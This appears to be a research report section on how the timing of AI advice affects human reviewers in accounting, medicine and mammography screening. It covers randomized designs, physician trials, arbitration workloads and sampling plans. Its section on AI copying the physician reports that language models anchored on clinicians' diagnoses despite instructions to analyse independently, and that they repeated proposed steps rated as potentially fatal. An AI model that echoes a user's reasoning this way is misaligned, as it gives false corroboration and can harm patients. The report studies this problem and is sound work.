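In *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, Huang, Xiao and Wang (November 2026) propose a procedure that hides the AI's output until the accountant has recorded a conclusion, the main evidence behind it and a confidence level from 0% to 100%. The added detail makes a placeholder more work to produce and easier to spot. But writing down reasons for a conclusion may also make it harder to abandon. Huang and colleagues call it an open question whether the first estimate reduces harmful reliance or strengthens a mistaken starting point.

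### Randomly assigned comparison groups

An organisation can test how its own reviewers behave by randomly assigning cases or reviewers to three arrangements: the reviewer sees the algorithm's output immediately, sees it only after recording a judgment, or never sees it. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so differences between their results show the effect of the arrangement.

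Suppose the results for a yes-or-no decision look like this, and that nobody abandons a first judgment that already matches the algorithm:

| Arrangement | First judgment matches the algorithm | Final judgment matches the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Never sees the output | not recorded separately | 80% |
| Judges first, then sees the output | 76% | 84% |
| Sees the output at once | not recorded | 90% |

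Reviewers who judged first disagreed with the algorithm in 24% of cases and switched in 8%, so their recorded switching rate is a third. People who never saw the algorithm's output disagreed with it in only 20% of cases. Since the groups are otherwise alike, some of the first judgments were probably placeholders rather than considered decisions. If the unaided decisions are used as the baseline, seeing the output changed the decisions of reviewers who judged first in only 4% of cases, or a fifth of the 20%. For reviewers who saw the output at once, the figure is 10%, or half. The recorded rate of a third therefore overstates the algorithm's influence on reviewers who judged first and understates its influence on those who saw the output at once.

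Like the control-group method in *Beyond AI advice*, these comparisons give only group averages and net changes, so movements toward and away from the algorithm can cancel out. Recorded first judgments show how each person's judgment changed, and the comparison groups show how far to trust that detail. If the organisation also knows the right answers, it can use the same groups to see which arrangement leads to better final decisions. The next section discusses trials of this question among physicians.

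Assigning cases rather than reviewers to the three arrangements means every reviewer works under all of them, so differences in skill cancel out and the organisation needs fewer people. But habits can carry over from one arrangement to another. Green and Chen's participants learned from the algorithm's earlier predictions, so a reviewer who sees the output on Monday may not give unaided judgments on Tuesday. Assigning each reviewer to one arrangement prevents this, but with only a handful of reviewers in each, chance differences between people can hide the effect, as they might have in the veterinary study.

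Mixing the cases, as in the FDA's suggestion to withhold the output from some of them, also discourages placeholders, because any first judgment may turn out to be the final one. However, if reviewers always think the output might appear, the organisation won't learn how they judge when they expect no help. To find out, it would have to tell some of them beforehand that they won't get any.

Detecting small effects requires many cases. An organisation would need about 490 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 84% and 90% in the table, and about 3,500 in each group for the gap between 89% and 91% in the veterinary study. Both figures are for independent cases, and the organisation would need more when each reviewer handles many of them.

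Researchers have withheld algorithmic advice even in court, where one field experiment gave a judge a pretrial risk score only for randomly selected cases. Withholding a useful algorithm may seem unfair to the people concerned. Where this is unacceptable, an organisation can still compare reviewers who see the algorithm's output at once with those who judge first. That comparison shows whether recording a first judgment changes final decisions, but not whether the first judgments are as careful as unaided ones.

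An experiment in which everyone judges first can't answer either question. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their planned study, which would compare accountants who receive no AI advice, advice alone, or advice plus further checks. All of the accountants would record an initial estimate, so the study could not show what difference the estimate makes.

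## Are final decisions better when the person judges first?

Recording reviewers' first judgments helps an organisation see how much they defer to the AI, but it doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. If physicians cling to their first diagnoses, a hospital could make more wrong diagnoses than before, even with an excellent record of who deferred. Showing physicians the AI's output at once could improve their decisions but hide how they reached them.

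Trials comparing judgments made before and after seeing the AI's advice have had conflicting results. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, 2025) found that physicians diagnosed best when they saw the AI's advice after making their own diagnosis. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored about as well overall as those who judged first, and better on the decisions that matter most to patients.

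### Two trials with physicians

Yin and colleagues asked physicians to think aloud while diagnosing. The physicians received the AI's advice after making an initial diagnosis, received it together with the clinical information, or received no advice. They were most accurate when they received advice after their initial diagnosis and least accurate without AI. Their calibration, meaning how well their confidence matched their accuracy, followed the same order.

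Physicians who diagnosed first studied the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning. They were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. They also gained more from good advice that contradicted their diagnosis, the opposite of what we would expect if committing to a diagnosis had entrenched them. But thinking aloud may have contributed to this result, because it is hard to enter a placeholder diagnosis while explaining it to a researcher. A physician working silently through a long list of patients could easily enter one.

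Everett and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on diagnosis. Their 70 participants, almost all specialists in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Clinicians in the AI-first group could use the AI from the start. Those in the AI-second group first answered using conventional resources such as Google and PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, and then revised or kept their answers. In both groups the AI could produce a table comparing its reasoning with the clinician's.

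| | Without AI | AI second | AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | the AI-second group's first answers | 43 | 27 |
| Completed cases | 146 | 146 | 108 |
| Average score | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Average time per case | not reported | 688 seconds | 631 seconds |

The AI-first and AI-second groups both scored significantly higher than clinicians without AI. The AI-first group scored three points higher than the AI-second group, but the difference was not significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 points in favour of AI first. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a ten-point gap, so it can't rule out a smaller difference that would still matter in a hospital.

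The final diagnosis and next steps account for four of the 19 points in the score. On those four, AI-first clinicians scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). On the evidence for and against each diagnosis, which accounts for most of the other points, the groups scored almost the same.

The 8.9-point gap is the trial's best evidence for showing the AI first, but it isn't strong. It was one of several secondary outcomes, and the researchers tested it with a simple comparison of cases. Each clinician contributed about four cases, and cases from the same clinician tend to be similar, so the test probably makes the result look more certain than it is. Everett and colleagues describe the whole trial as exploratory.

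No separate group worked without AI, so the 75% baseline comes from the AI-second clinicians' first answers. The rise from 75% to 82% could therefore partly reflect rushed first answers or the benefit of a second look, as in sequential reading.

Clinicians in the AI-second group judged each case before seeing the AI's output. After they saw it, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

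The paper gives the score of the AI working alone as 90% in its abstract and 87% in its results. The 87% appears to be the mean and the 90% a rounded median, since the discussion gives a median of 89.5%. The clinicians' scores are means, so 87% is the fairer figure to compare them with. Neither group of clinicians outscored the AI on either figure.

The AI-second clinicians took 57 seconds longer per case, but the difference was not statistically significant. Six of them had not followed the instructions in at least one case. Excluding those six raised the group's average time to 723 seconds and widened the difference to 92 seconds, which was statistically significant. But excluding people from only one group weakens the protection of random assignment, because the remaining clinicians may have been more careful and slower anyway.

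### When the AI copies the physician

The AI in this trial worked from different information in the two groups. It was given only the case in the AI-first group, but in the AI-second group it was also given the clinician's answers. The researchers had instructed it to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the answers were already in the text it was working from.

To see whether the instruction worked, Everett and colleagues sampled 29 cases from each group, using two of the six patient descriptions. They checked how often the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of a clinician's initial diagnoses. The AI-first cases had no initial diagnoses, so they used those of AI-second clinicians who had worked on the same patient. The AI-first comparison shows how often the lists would match if the AI had never seen the clinician's answer.

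| The AI's output contained all of the clinician's | AI had not seen the clinician's answer | AI had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| Next steps | 24% | 52% |

The AI had anchored on the clinician's diagnoses, which may help explain why AI-second clinicians did worse on the final diagnosis and next steps. The system offered five possible diagnoses, so when three repeated the clinician's own, only two could be new. The trial therefore compared early, independent advice with late advice that partly repeated the clinician's answers. It can't show how AI-second clinicians would have done with an AI that hadn't seen their answers.

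When the AI copies the reviewer, it also spoils the measurements described in this report. If the reviewer's first judgment matches the output, they look like two independent opinions, but the AI may only have repeated what the reviewer wrote. Agreement that comes from copying adds no support for the answer, just as when a reviewer copies the algorithm.

The weight of advice also becomes misleading when the AI sees the person's judgment before advising. Suppose a doctor puts a risk at 40 and the AI, working alone, would put it at 60. The AI reads the doctor's estimate and advises 50, and the doctor settles on 48. The recorded weight is 8/10 = 0.8, which makes the doctor look deferential. The weight relative to the AI's independent estimate is 8/20 = 0.4, and the AI moved further toward the doctor than the doctor moved toward the AI.

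In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight language models. Working alone, each model first analysed 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It then received the same cases with a clinician's reasoning attached and an instruction to conduct its own analysis. The share of runs in which the model listed at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. For GPT-4o on cases from the Everett trial, it rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

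Whether this helped depended on whether the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis. When it did, the models included that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average than when they worked alone. Some of that gain is repetition, since the models had just read the answer. When the clinician's list left the correct diagnosis out, the models included it 5.4 points less often. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's rate did not fall on its high reasoning setting. Most of the models without a significant drop had larger reasoning budgets.

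A clinician with the wrong diagnosis most needs an independent second opinion, but some of these models were least able to give one in that situation. Models also repeated proposed next steps that clinician raters had said could contribute to a patient's death. GPT-4o repeated 78% of these steps, and Gemini 3 Pro on the high setting repeated 11%. Lopez and colleagues ran each model 20 times per case and found that keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average rate from 32% to 5%. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain also recovered accuracy lost to misleading input in the three models where they tried it.

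A simpler safeguard is to run the AI on the case alone and store its answer before anyone enters a judgment into the same conversation. The software can then reveal the answer once the physician has recorded a diagnosis. An image classifier that never reads the radiologist's report is already independent. The official procedure in the Everett trial removed this independence, but some clinicians who departed from the instructions preserved it by pasting in only the case description.

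The stored answer should also stay on record after the discussion begins, because the model may change its answer. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), a model faced repeated disagreement over ten rounds. It changed its answer in 22.7% of trials when the disagreement had no stated source, and in 9.7% when it came from a physician. An auditor who saved only the end of such a conversation could mistake a changed answer for agreement from the start.

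### How accurate the AI is compared with the person

Trials may conflict partly because the quality of the advice differs. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from INSEAD, reports two laboratory experiments in which teams made predictions with an algorithm's help. Teams performed better when the advice came early, because they adopted it more readily. The second experiment also varied the algorithm's quality, and early advice from a poor algorithm made the teams perform worse.

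*Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* found the same effect on adoption among individuals. Participants watched contestants on the television show *Golden Balls* talk and tried to predict whether they would then cooperate. An algorithm was significantly better at this than the participants, who relied more on its flags when these appeared before the video than after it.

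For yes-or-no questions, relying more on the AI whether it is right or wrong improves decisions if the AI is more accurate than the person, and worsens them if it is less accurate. Suppose the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the person in 800. However much their errors overlap, the AI must be right in exactly 100 more of their disagreements than the person is. If seeing the output at once makes people adopt it in an extra tenth of the disagreements where it is right and an extra tenth of those where it is wrong, they gain ten right answers overall.

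Seeing the output early may also make people worse at telling good advice from bad, as it did in Yin and colleagues' trial. The AI then has to be better than the person by some margin before showing it early pays off. The next table assumes a person who is right 80% of the time alone, an AI with independent errors, and the following behaviour in cases where the two would disagree:

- A person who judges first adopts the AI's answer in 50% of cases where it is right and 15% where it is wrong.
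- A person who sees the output at once ends up with it in 75% of cases where it is right and 45% where it is wrong.

| Accuracy of the AI | Person judges first | Person sees the output at once |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 83.4% | 79.7% |
| 80% | 85.6% | 84.8% |
| 90% | 87.8% | 89.9% |

The order that produces better decisions changes when the AI's accuracy reaches about 83%. In practice, this threshold depends on the adoption rates, which an organisation would have to measure for its own reviewers. In the bottom row, a person who always copied the AI would be right in 90% of cases, slightly more often than under either arrangement.

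The INSEAD results fit this account, and so does the Everett trial, where the AI scored 87% and clinicians working without it scored 75%. Yin and colleagues' results fit less well, because if judging first makes physicians both more receptive to correct advice that contradicts them and better at rejecting wrong advice, it is the better order however accurate the AI is. By contrast, the veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study followed the AI less often after judging first, whether it was right or wrong.

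How easily people can check the advice may explain some of the difference. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined which kinds of questions led people to use an AI's suggestions well or badly. On questions about long texts, people seemed to override correct suggestions because they had formed a strong opinion from their first reading. Suggestions also failed when checking them took more effort than answering the question had. But when the AI flagged behaviour that people would otherwise have dismissed as harmless, they looked again and detected the problem. A late suggestion gives a physician a reason to reopen the case if it points to something specific, rather than just stating a verdict that the physician may only dispute.

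Professional pride could make it harder to persuade physicians to record a diagnosis before seeing an AI's advice. Ackerhans, Wehkamp and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, gave 292 medical students and physicians descriptions of an imaginary AI for predicting sepsis. Participants perceived a greater threat to their professional identity when the system required a signature for decisions based on the AI. Recording a diagnosis and then seeing the AI contradict it could feel similar, because the physician's mistake stays on record. However, the experiment did not vary when the advice appeared, and it measured perceptions of a scenario rather than decisions about patients.

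Colleagues' opinions may also affect how physicians use AI. Medical Economics (2025) describes an experiment in which 276 clinicians rated a physician who used AI as the main decision tool, used it to check their own plan, or, as far as the raters knew, did not use it. Ratings fell as the physician's dependence on AI became more visible. Physicians may therefore prefer to judge first and check their work with AI, yet hesitate to switch when its answer differs from theirs.

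### Showing the AI only when it disagrees

Kokje et al. tested a version of late advice in which people saw the AI's answer only if it differed from their own. The 86 participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person. They judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 with the AI's answer visible from the start, and 40 in which they answered first and could revise their answer if the AI's differed. The AI was right for 92.5% of pairs.

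| Share of all decisions | Verdict visible at once | Verdict shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, final answer wrong | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| AI wrong, final answer also wrong | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Total errors | 7.7% | 6.8% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two arrangements, and both were more accurate than working without AI. People who judged first switched in about 59% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 16% of those where it was wrong. This raised their accuracy from about 88% to 93.2%, slightly above the AI's own 92.5%.

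People who saw the AI's verdict at once did better than people who judged first when the AI was wrong, and worse when it was right, which is not what anchoring would predict. In the judge-first arrangement, 1.9 of the 2.8 percentage points of shared errors came from people who had already made the AI's mistake on their own. They were not deferring to the AI. Its verdict matched theirs, so they had no reason to look again.

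It is less clear why people who saw a wrong verdict at once did not make even more of these errors. They may have searched for faults in it, as people did in Rader and colleagues' age-guessing experiments. The AI was wrong on only nine of the 120 face pairs, so quirks in a few faces could also have produced the difference.

### Letting someone else settle the disagreement

An organisation can also collect the first judgment and never ask that person to revise it. *Beyond AI advice* examines one such procedure, the *hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and an AI judge the case independently, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

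The researchers recombined more than 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets instead of running a new trial. The decisions covered tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The researchers then compared the results with those of people who had received AI advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average.

The gain came from cases where the person and the AI disagreed. On average, out of every 100 cases, only the AI was right in 21 and only the person was right in 13.

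| How the disagreement ends | AI right (21 cases) | Person right (13 cases) | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person revises or keeps the first answer | 34% right | 80% right | about 17.5 |
| A second person breaks the tie | 71% right | 47% right | about 21 |
| The AI's answer always stands | 100% right | 0% right | 21 |

People who revised their own answers kept too many wrong ones. The tiebreakers had no first answer to defend and sided with the AI far more often. But on these averages, they did no better than a rule of always following the AI. Much of the tree's advantage over ordinary advice therefore seems to come from giving more influence to an AI that was usually right.

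The tiebreaker's skill makes a large difference. For the least accurate third of people, the tree did 17 percentage points better than AI advice when the tiebreaker came from the most accurate third, but about one point worse when the tiebreaker was also among the least accurate. On tasks where people could barely beat chance, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, the tree did worse than advice with explanations in three comparisons. A hospital that used this procedure would do best to send disagreements to its strongest diagnosticians.

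### What counts as a better decision

The choice of outcome can also change which order looks better. In the Everett trial, clinicians who saw the AI first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps, but there was almost no difference in how well they set out the evidence. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), an experiment on when teams doing creative work get access to generative AI, found that giving a small credit for breadth reversed its conclusion about late access. It recommends that organisations decide whether they value depth or breadth before judging whether a deployment works.

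Immediate accuracy also doesn't measure what people learn. In the INSEAD experiments, teams that received early advice made better predictions as long as the algorithm was good, but they put less effort into working out together how the predictors related to the outcome. That reasoning would help them notice when the algorithm performed poorly. The researchers suggest that later advice supports the long-term development of expertise, though experiments of this kind are too short to confirm it. A hospital with many trainees might still have them judge practice cases before seeing the AI's advice, accepting slightly less accurate decisions so that they do this reasoning, and show them the advice first when a patient's treatment depends on the answer.

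## What do these designs cost, and can they be run on a sample of cases?

Reviewers who judge first usually need more time, and they don't use some of the good advice they then receive. Keeping the human and AI readings fully independent requires fewer human readings but more arbitration. An organisation that mainly wants to know how much its reviewers defer can ask for first judgments in only a random sample of cases, which limits these drawbacks to that sample.

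### Reading times

Much of the timing evidence comes from radiologists who looked for nodules, or small growths, on CT scans of the lungs. Ewals, van der Wulp and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, reviewed 17 studies. Compared with reading without AI, concurrent reading was 11% to 30% faster, while second reading (the sequential arrangement) was 11% to 26% slower. Two of the studies, by Hsu and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, timed both arrangements:

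| | Without AI | Concurrent reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu: time per scan | 156 seconds | 124 seconds | 197 seconds |
| Hsu: nodules found | 64% | 80% | 82% |
| Hu: time per scan | 235 seconds | 165 seconds | 294 seconds |
| Hu: nodules found | 44% | 65% | 67% |

For a hospital that already shows the AI's output from the start, judging first adds the difference between the last two columns, which is 73 seconds per scan in Hsu's study and 129 seconds in Hu's.

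In return, radiologists found about two percentage points more nodules. Hsu's six readers found 41 more nodules across 900 readings, or one for about every 27 minutes of extra reading. All were 10 mm or smaller, and many nodules of that size are harmless. The gain is also uncertain because the confidence intervals for the two arrangements overlap. Ewals and colleagues consider concurrent reading much more feasible because it saves time. Gleeson and colleagues report that second reading has a reputation as a "time-thief" because experienced radiologists already find most nodules and lose time dismissing false marks.

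Newer evidence is less clear. A 2026 meta-analysis of nodule studies, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, found that second reading added 78 seconds per case and concurrent reading saved 11 seconds, but neither difference was statistically significant. If the p-values come from a standard test, the 95% confidence interval for second reading runs from about 20 seconds saved to about three minutes added. According to the meta-analysis, second reading also has a benefit that reading times don't measure, because radiologists who interpret scans before seeing the AI's marks keep practising their own skills.

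Results for other tasks vary. In the aneurysm study by Kim and colleagues, where radiologists had to look at the AI's marks first, average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. But in *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, a junior radiologist's median time rose from 107 to 122 seconds with AI, and a senior radiologist's from 89 to 103. Judging first had no clear effect on speed for the clinicians in *From Tool to Teammate* or the veterinary radiologists.

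The same delay adds proportionally more to a short task. In the German screening programme studied by Eisemann and colleagues, the median reading time was 16 seconds for mammograms that the AI tagged as normal and 30 seconds for those it left unclassified. An extra 30 seconds would double the median time for an unclassified mammogram but add about a fifth to the time for one of Hsu's CT scans.

### Fewer readings, more arbitration

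When an AI replaces one of two human readers and neither sees the other's verdict, the number of human readings falls by half. But the AI and the remaining reader usually disagree more often than two people would, and someone has to settle those disagreements.

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial called ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists and an AI independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women, and any suspicious reading led to a discussion between two radiologists. The researchers could therefore compare different combinations of readers on the same women. With one radiologist and the AI, 4,972 women would have needed a discussion, 21% more than the 4,104 with two radiologists. One radiologist and the AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists.

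For every 100,000 women, the change would save 100,000 readings and add 1,562 discussions. Each discussion would have to take as much of the radiologists' time as 64 readings to cancel out the saving.

The added arbitration was much greater in *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening* (2023), an Australian evaluation by Marinovich and colleagues. They paired the first radiologist's past reading of 108,970 mammograms with an AI's reading and simulated the arbitration. The AI raised many more false alarms than the radiologists, correctly clearing only 81% of women without cancer compared with their 97%, and arbitrations rose from 5,415 to 21,960. Total human readings, including arbitrations, still fell by 41.4%, but cancer detection also fell, from 6.97 to 6.37 per 1,000 women.

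Counting readings treats an arbitration as no more work than an ordinary reading. The British study *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* assumes that an arbitration takes five times as long. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), which simulated the change at five British screening services, makes the same assumption. The table applies it to all four studies.

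| | Initial human readings | Arbitrations | Total reader time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dembrower and colleagues | −50% | +21% | −39% |
| *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening* | −50% | +306% | −11% |
| *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* | −50% | +53% | −34% |
| Kelly and colleagues | −46% | +60% | −32% |

The third row differs from the 40% saving reported in the study, which the study's published counts don't reproduce. Counting each arbitration as five readings is probably too high for the Australian programme, because a single radiologist arbitrates. The programme's piece rates imply that an arbitration pays about twice as much as an ordinary reading, and at those rates the cost of reading fell by a third.

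Local arbitration rules also affect the increase. One of the two centres in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader* arbitrated only disagreements, and its arbitrations rose by 142%. The other already arbitrated every case that either reader wanted to recall, so its arbitrations rose by only 22%.

An AI that flags more cases than expected can greatly increase the arbitration workload. When Kelly and colleagues ran their AI in the background at two services, it initially flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set its threshold using data from 2016 and had to adjust it after about two weeks.

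### Good advice that nobody uses

People who judge first often keep a wrong answer after seeing the right one, as most did in *Beyond AI advice*. Arbitrators can also fail to use good advice.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader* followed the women for more than three years, so it could identify those who later developed cancer. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged about a third of the women whose cancers appeared between screenings or at the next one. After arbitration, only 8% to 9% of these women would have been recalled. In total, the arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI, including some for cancers that the original screening had found.

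Useful advice was lost in only some of these 93 cases. In 36 of the 84 with a known tumour location, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators had good reason to reject those marks. Arbitration also prevented many unnecessary recalls, raising the share of healthy women correctly cleared from 88.2% to 96.8%.

The Swedish trial suggests another reason why arbitrators reject an AI's advice. Its published totals imply that the AI alone flagged 1,898 women, and that the radiologists who discussed these cases recalled 87 of them (5%). They recalled 40% of the women whom at least one radiologist had flagged. Dembrower and colleagues think that knowing two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious nudged the radiologists toward deciding against recall.

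Of the 87 women recalled on the AI's flag alone, 19 (22%) had cancer, compared with 15% of the other women recalled. This suggests that the radiologists demanded stronger evidence when only the AI was suspicious, rather than simply finding its flags less convincing, although the difference could be due to chance.

### Reviewers who don't want to look dependent

A record of who switched also shows managers how much each reviewer relies on the algorithm. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether this visibility discourages people from using good advice. He hired 450 US-based freelancers through Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "dog" or "truck". For each image, they chose a category, saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. He truthfully told them that the AI was right 85% of the time.

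The job paid $10, and a human resources specialist's ratings helped decide who could repeat it for $20. The specialist saw how accurate each worker's final answers were and, for a randomly chosen two-thirds of the workers, also how often they had changed an answer after seeing the AI's recommendation. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task.

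| | Reliance hidden from the specialist | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched, as a share of all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, as a share of initial disagreements | 64% | 56% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The second row is the switching rate defined earlier. Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first choices, but those choices were no more accurate. These workers were also no more selective about when to switch. When Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the other group's switches in a simulation, that group's gain from the AI fell to almost exactly the same level as that of the workers whose reliance was visible.

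A worker who always followed the AI would have been right 85% of the time. Holding on to first answers therefore lowered accuracy by about six percentage points even when reliance was hidden, and making reliance visible lowered it by almost three more.

Half of the workers whose reliance was visible also learned that the specialist had been assured of their strong record on Upwork, but this made no difference. The workers were right to expect a penalty. When Almog later asked some of them to rate other workers, with a bonus for predicting accuracy, they lowered their ratings slightly more for three extra switches than for one wrong answer.

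All the participants judged first, so the experiment measures the effect of an evaluator seeing how much they relied on the AI, not the effect of judging first. But Almog notes that workers can tell from the judge-first procedure that someone is reliably tracking how often they adopt the AI's advice. The effect of being observed could also reverse where managers criticise people for overruling the algorithm.

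### How many cases a sample needs

A sample limits all these costs, but its size depends on how often reviewers disagree with the algorithm. To estimate a switching rate *p* to within a margin *E* with 95% confidence, an organisation needs about this many initial disagreements:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *E*²

For a rate near 30% and a margin of five percentage points, the sample needs 3.84 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05², or 323, disagreements. Nobody knows which cases will produce a disagreement until the reviewer has judged them, so reviewers must judge many more than 323 cases to find that many. The next table assumes that each first judgment takes 30 extra seconds.

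| Share of cases with an initial disagreement | Cases judged first | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,460 | 54 hours |
| 10% | 3,230 | 27 hours |
| 20% | 1,615 | 13 hours |
| 30% | 1,077 | 9 hours |

If reviewers disagree with the algorithm in 10% of cases, the organisation therefore needs about 3,230 cases and 27 hours. The time would rise to 65 hours with the extra 73 seconds per scan from Hsu's study, and to 116 hours with the 129 seconds from Hu's. Accepting a margin of ten points instead of five would reduce the requirement to about 81 disagreements, or 810 cases and seven hours.

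Finding out whether reviewers switch in the right cases takes a larger sample. If the algorithm is right in 80% of disagreements, it is wrong in only about 65 of the 323. If reviewers give up a correct answer in about 30% of those 65, the margin of error on that rate is 11 percentage points. Reducing it to five points would take about 16,150 cases and 135 hours, and someone would also have to establish the right answer in each disagreement.

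### Why measuring each reviewer is expensive

The 3,230 cases give one estimate for a whole team. Measuring each of 20 reviewers equally well would take 64,600 cases and about 540 hours.

Some reviewers may not see enough cases. Cooper and colleagues note that readers in England's breast screening programme must examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year, so a reader at that minimum would have to make an independent first judgment on almost two thirds of a year's cases. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* used about two years of English records. The median reader had 3,565 readings of women who had attended before, so only slightly more than half of the readers would have had enough readings of this kind.

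If 20 reviewers share the 3,230 cases, each judges about 160 and disagrees with the algorithm in about 16. The margin on an individual switching rate is then about 22 points, so a reviewer whose true rate is 30% could appear to switch 10% or 50% of the time. Even if all 20 had a true rate of 30%, there would be a 79% chance that at least one switched in half or more of their disagreements, and a manager who singled out that reviewer for training would be reacting to chance.

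Differences between reviewers also limit what a small team can show about a larger workforce. If true switching rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, an estimate of the workforce's average from 20 randomly chosen reviewers has a margin of error of at least about 6.6 points, however many cases they judge. Adding reviewers would therefore help more than adding cases.

### Choosing the cases at random

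Suppose that 80% of cases are routine and 20% are difficult. Reviewers disagree with the algorithm in 5% of routine cases and switch in a fifth of those disagreements. In difficult cases, they disagree 30% of the time and switch in half of those disagreements. Overall, they switch in 38% of all disagreements. If a manager picks interesting cases and half of the sample is difficult, the measured rate will be 46%, even though reviewers behave the same way in each type of case.

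Random selection avoids this problem. Software can make the choice when a reviewer opens a case, so neither the manager nor the reviewer influences it. If a hospital exempts emergencies because of the delay, the results apply only to its other cases.

The organisation can still include a larger share of difficult cases if it can identify them beforehand, for example from the algorithm's score. It would choose cases at random within the routine and difficult groups, then weight each group's results by its share of ordinary work. In this example, a sample split equally between the two groups would need about a fifth fewer cases for the same precision, because difficult cases produce more disagreements.

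### When reviewers know which cases are in the sample

Reviewers who normally see the output at once will recognise a sampled case when the software hides the output and asks for their judgment. They may then take more care than usual or become more reluctant to switch. In Almog's experiment, workers' switching rate fell by eight points when an evaluator could see how much they relied on the advice, which is more than the five-point margin in the sampling plan. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of this altered behaviour, but it still would not show how reviewers normally behave.

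Random selection stops reviewers from preparing for the sample. Radiologists can work differently throughout an announced audit week, but they can't save their effort for the audited cases if any case might require a first judgment. They may still become more careful in all of them.

The organisation can check how much the procedure changes decisions by comparing final decisions in sampled cases with those in the rest, as with the randomly assigned groups described earlier. This takes no extra work from reviewers. Suppose final decisions differ from the algorithm's in 7% of sampled cases but only 4% of the rest. Reviewers then follow the algorithm more in their ordinary work than in the sample, so the sampled switching rate understates the algorithm's usual influence. With 3,230 sampled cases and about ten times as many others, the organisation would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap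 of about 1.3 percentage points.

It can also withhold individual switching rates from anyone who decides on pay or promotion, and tell reviewers that it does. The workers in Almog's study relied on the AI more when they knew the specialist would see only their accuracy, even though the software still recorded every switch.
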